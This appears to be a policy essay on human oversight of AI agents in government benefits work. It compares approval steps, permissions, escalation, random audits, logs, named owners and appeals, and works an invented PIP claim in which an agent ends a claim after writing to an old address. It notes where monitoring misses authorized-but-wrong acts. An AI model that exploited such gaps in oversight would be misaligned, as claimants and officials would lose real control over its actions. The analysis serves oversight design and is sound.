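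Keeping an official "in the loop" takes a lot of staff time if it means approving every step. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a month, each with 20 steps, and an official takes two minutes to approve a step. The approvals would take about 6,700 hours a month, or the full working time of 42 people. Officials who did nothing else would probably start approving steps without reading them.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences". The comparison is crude, but he is right about responsibility. A department that dismisses its reviewers still owes claimants an explanation, and US agencies must still provide human oversight of high-impact AI.

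Another objection is that Rojas's controls address a different risk. Network monitoring can detect an agent that opens files it has no reason to open, but not one that is authorized to open a claimant's file and then wrongly ends the claim. Rojas works in IT security, where these controls are suitable, and he was not presenting a plan for benefit decisions.

Monitoring also takes staff time. If it flags 2% of 10,000 cases a month and each takes 15 minutes to examine, staff need 50 hours a month to examine them. An agency without those hours has no human on the loop either. If an agent saves less time than an adequate check would take, the shortage of staff is a reason not to use the agent for that work.

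Rojas is right about individual steps but has not shown that the same argument holds for acts that could seriously harm someone. A department can realistically have people approve some of an agent's actions, provided that it chooses those actions well.

### Seven designs for human checks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people stop or correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, they study many cases together and change the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. The framework is conceptual and came out of a research seminar, but it explains why no single check is enough. Someone reviewing one case cannot see a pattern across thousands, and by the time a systemic review finds the pattern, it is too late to help the first claimants affected.

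| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before irreversible acts | A wrong act, if the approver sees the evidence | Earlier omissions, and harmful acts that nobody put on the list | Staff time and delay for each act |
| Limited permissions | Acts outside the agent's job | Wrong acts within its job | Set-up, and more cases the agent cannot finish |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | Doubtful cases that a rule or the agent flags | Confident mistakes | Staff time on flagged cases |
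| Random audits | Common errors, including unsuspected ones | Rare errors; harm already done | Expert time on each audited case |
| Complete logs | Nothing alone, but they let people reconstruct events | Information the agent never looked for | Storage, privacy risks and reading time |
| A named owner | Faults that recur or cross departments | Most individual errors | A post with real power to stop the agent |
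| Appeal to a person who decides afresh | Errors that people challenge | Errors that people do not notice or contest | Staff time, and delay and stress for claimants |

Nobody seems to have compared these designs on a working government agent, so the evidence comes mostly from simpler systems.

Requiring officials to approve a system's output has a mixed record. Polish clerks almost never rejected a profile, while hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had other evidence to consult, rejected a third of the scores that called for an investigation. An official who approves an agent's actions will also need other evidence. If the screen shows only "End claim: no reply received", the official can't tell that the letter went to an old address.

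Departments also have to decide which actions count as irreversible. Sending medical details to the wrong person clearly does. A wrong payment may count too, even though the department can ask for the money back, because recovering it from someone who has already spent it may do more harm than the original error. It would be safer to judge an action by how hard its consequences are to undo for the person affected.

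**Limited permissions** keep working when officials are tired. An agent that has no access to the function that stops payments cannot stop one, even if it misreads a letter. Kyslyi says that Diia.AI's restrictions block unauthorised requests and that the system masks personal data before a request reaches the cloud model. These are the developer's own assurances. Limited permissions would not have prevented Robodebt's errors, because the system had access to the right tax records but used them in the wrong calculation.

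**Escalation** depends on who or what decides that a case is uncertain. RBC-Ukraine reports that AI handles more than 90% of support enquiries about Ukraine's digital services, while staff take the complex ones. That figure doesn't show how many of the AI's answers were correct. A language model can be wrong without any sign of doubt, so fixed triggers are safer than relying on the model's confidence. For example, an agent could be required to stop whenever two documents conflict or a claimant has told the department about a serious illness.

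Suppose an agent makes errors in 40 of 1,000 cases and escalates 100 cases to officials, including 24 of the 40 with errors. If officials correct all 24, the other 16 errors remain among the 900 cases that nobody reads, an error rate of about 1.8%.

**Random audits** are the way to find those errors. If 1% of cases contain an error, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one is:

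1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An audit of 300 cases that finds no errors is reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%. To get the same assurance about a rate of 0.1%, auditors would need to check about 3,000 cases. The number of cases matters far more than their share of the caseload. Home Office specialists checked 203 asylum summaries, a tiny share of the total. If 1% of all the summaries had contained errors, a random sample of that size would still have had an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the department knows how the specialists chose the summaries they checked.

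The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, the 95% falls to 78%, and they need to check about 600 cases to restore it. They also have to read the original documents to recognise omissions.

Random samples are also poor at finding errors that affect a small group. Suppose people with epilepsy make up 2% of claimants and the agent mishandles a tenth of their claims. Those errors affect only 0.2% of all claims, so a random sample of 300 has a 45% chance of including one. If auditors sample only that group, 29 cases are enough for a 95% chance. A department therefore also needs some targeted samples, but to choose them it must already suspect which groups are at risk.

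**Logs** support most of the other designs. An auditor with a full record of what the agent read, wrote and sent can find the step where a case went wrong. But an agent that handles 10,000 cases a month, with 20 steps in each, creates at least 200,000 entries a month, far more than anyone will read. Schmitz and colleagues found that existing tools often mix technical data with information about the case, and they recommend separate views for engineers and caseworkers.

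Departments also have to keep logs long enough for appeals. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months, but a claimant may take longer than that to learn of an error and reach a tribunal. A department that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence before anyone asks for it.

**A named owner** is accountable for the whole process, including the parts that run through other departments' systems. Robodebt had no such owner, but having one might not have stopped it, because senior people who knew about its problems let it continue. An owner who cannot pause the agent, or who learns about a model update only after it has gone live, would mainly take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

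Appeals work best when the person hearing them looks at the evidence again and makes a new decision, as Personal Independence Payment (PIP) tribunals already do. A reviewer who only checks whether the agent followed its instructions would uphold many bad results. Tribunal rulings correct the individual case but not the cause of the error, so the process owner should receive every successful appeal.

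Appeals offices may also become busier. Parazzoli and Monge distinguish agents that a government deploys from agents that citizens use to deal with the government. Citizens' agents can file applications, appeals and information requests much faster than a person could. The government cannot test these agents in advance or tell whether a citizen meant what the agent submitted. If an appeals office has a fixed number of staff, people with the best software could take up most of its time. Limiting the number of requests would protect the office, but whoever set the limits would in effect decide who gets a hearing.

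### What an overseer needs

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Authority corresponds to the power to intervene, and information and competence correspond to knowledge. Lack of time can undermine both knowledge and self-control, because a rushed or exhausted person may miss problems they know how to find.

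None of the four conditions corresponds to the last item, the intention to do the job properly. An official may have everything else and still not care, especially if the job is to approve actions that are nearly always right.

Faas and colleagues gave a small version of such a job to four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline answers. The workshops measured what participants thought of these approaches, not how many errors each approach caught, and nobody's benefits were at stake. The results still suggest that an office that asks people to check everything may pay for more work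 that is done less well.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a count of approvals or a list of trained reviewers cannot show that a department's oversight works.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two further tests, in a debate about autonomous weapons, for when people have "meaningful human control" over a system that acts without direct instructions. The tracking test requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing test requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own moral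 responsibility for its use.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. An agent might handle every claim as the law intends while nobody in the department understands how it works, in which case it passes the tracking test but fails the tracing test. Or an owner might know exactly how an agent works, including that it ignores evidence of illness, and use it anyway, in which case it fails the tracking test. Neither test requires a person to approve each action, so both suit agents better than a rule that does. However, the tests set no thresholds. For example, they do not specify how well an owner must understand a language model when even its developers cannot predict every output.

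### An agent on one PIP claim

In an invented example, DWP uses an agent for most of the administration of PIP claims. A claimant goes into hospital and then moves in with her sister. The agent sends the health questionnaire, and later a reminder, to her old address. Nobody replies, the deadline passes, and the agent ends the claim. A hospital letter with the new address is already in the file, but the agent's instructions are to use the address on the application.

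This claim would never reach the case managers who check every award. A department that put its only human check on the final decision would miss everyone who dropped out earlier. The table places checks at the steps where the harm could occur.

| What the agent does | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the questionnaire and a reminder | It uses an old address | Log; automatic escalation if the file contains a newer address |
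| Ends the claim after the deadline | The claimant had a good reason for not replying | Official approves |
| Asks a clinic for evidence | It sends health details to the wrong clinic | Permission to contact only clinics the claimant named |
| Files and summarises the reply | The summary omits a symptom | Page references; random audit against the full letter |
| Points out evidence relevant to each descriptor | It overlooks a conflict between the claimant and the clinic | Escalation of conflicts; a healthcare professional still chooses the descriptor |
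| Prepares the decision letter | The letter does not match the case manager's decision | Case manager decides from the evidence and approves the letter |

If the agent handles 10,000 claims a month and 500 reach the deadline without a questionnaire, the extra checking would take only two or three people, compared with 42 for approving every step. An official who spends ten minutes on each of the 500 needs about 83 hours, and a monthly audit of 300 claims, at an hour each, takes another 300 hours. Case managers also spend time on the award, but they do that already.

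Ten minutes allows the official to look through the file and try to phone the claimant, which two minutes would not. To make the right decision, the official also needs:

- the hospital letter and a list of the addresses the agent used
- knowledge of what counts as a good reason for a late form
- authority to extend the deadline without asking a manager, and without falling behind on a target for closed cases.

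If any of these is missing, the approval adds a name to the file and does little for the claimant.

DWP could run the tracking test before deploying the agent, using two test claims that are identical except that one file contains the hospital letter. PIP rules make an exception for people with a good reason for not returning the form, so the agent should treat the two claims differently. If it ends both, it is not tracking a reason that the law recognises. An official asked to approve the decision might catch the mistake, but DWP would know that the agent needed fixing.

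For the tracing test, an investigator would look for somebody who knew that the agent relied on the address in the application, understood how this could affect people who move, and had the power to change it. The process owner is the obvious candidate. But if the supplier chose the setting and never told the owner, the test fails even though the owner's name is in the records. To pass it, DWP would have to give the owner the agent's instructions before launch and after every update, with enough time and technical help to understand them.
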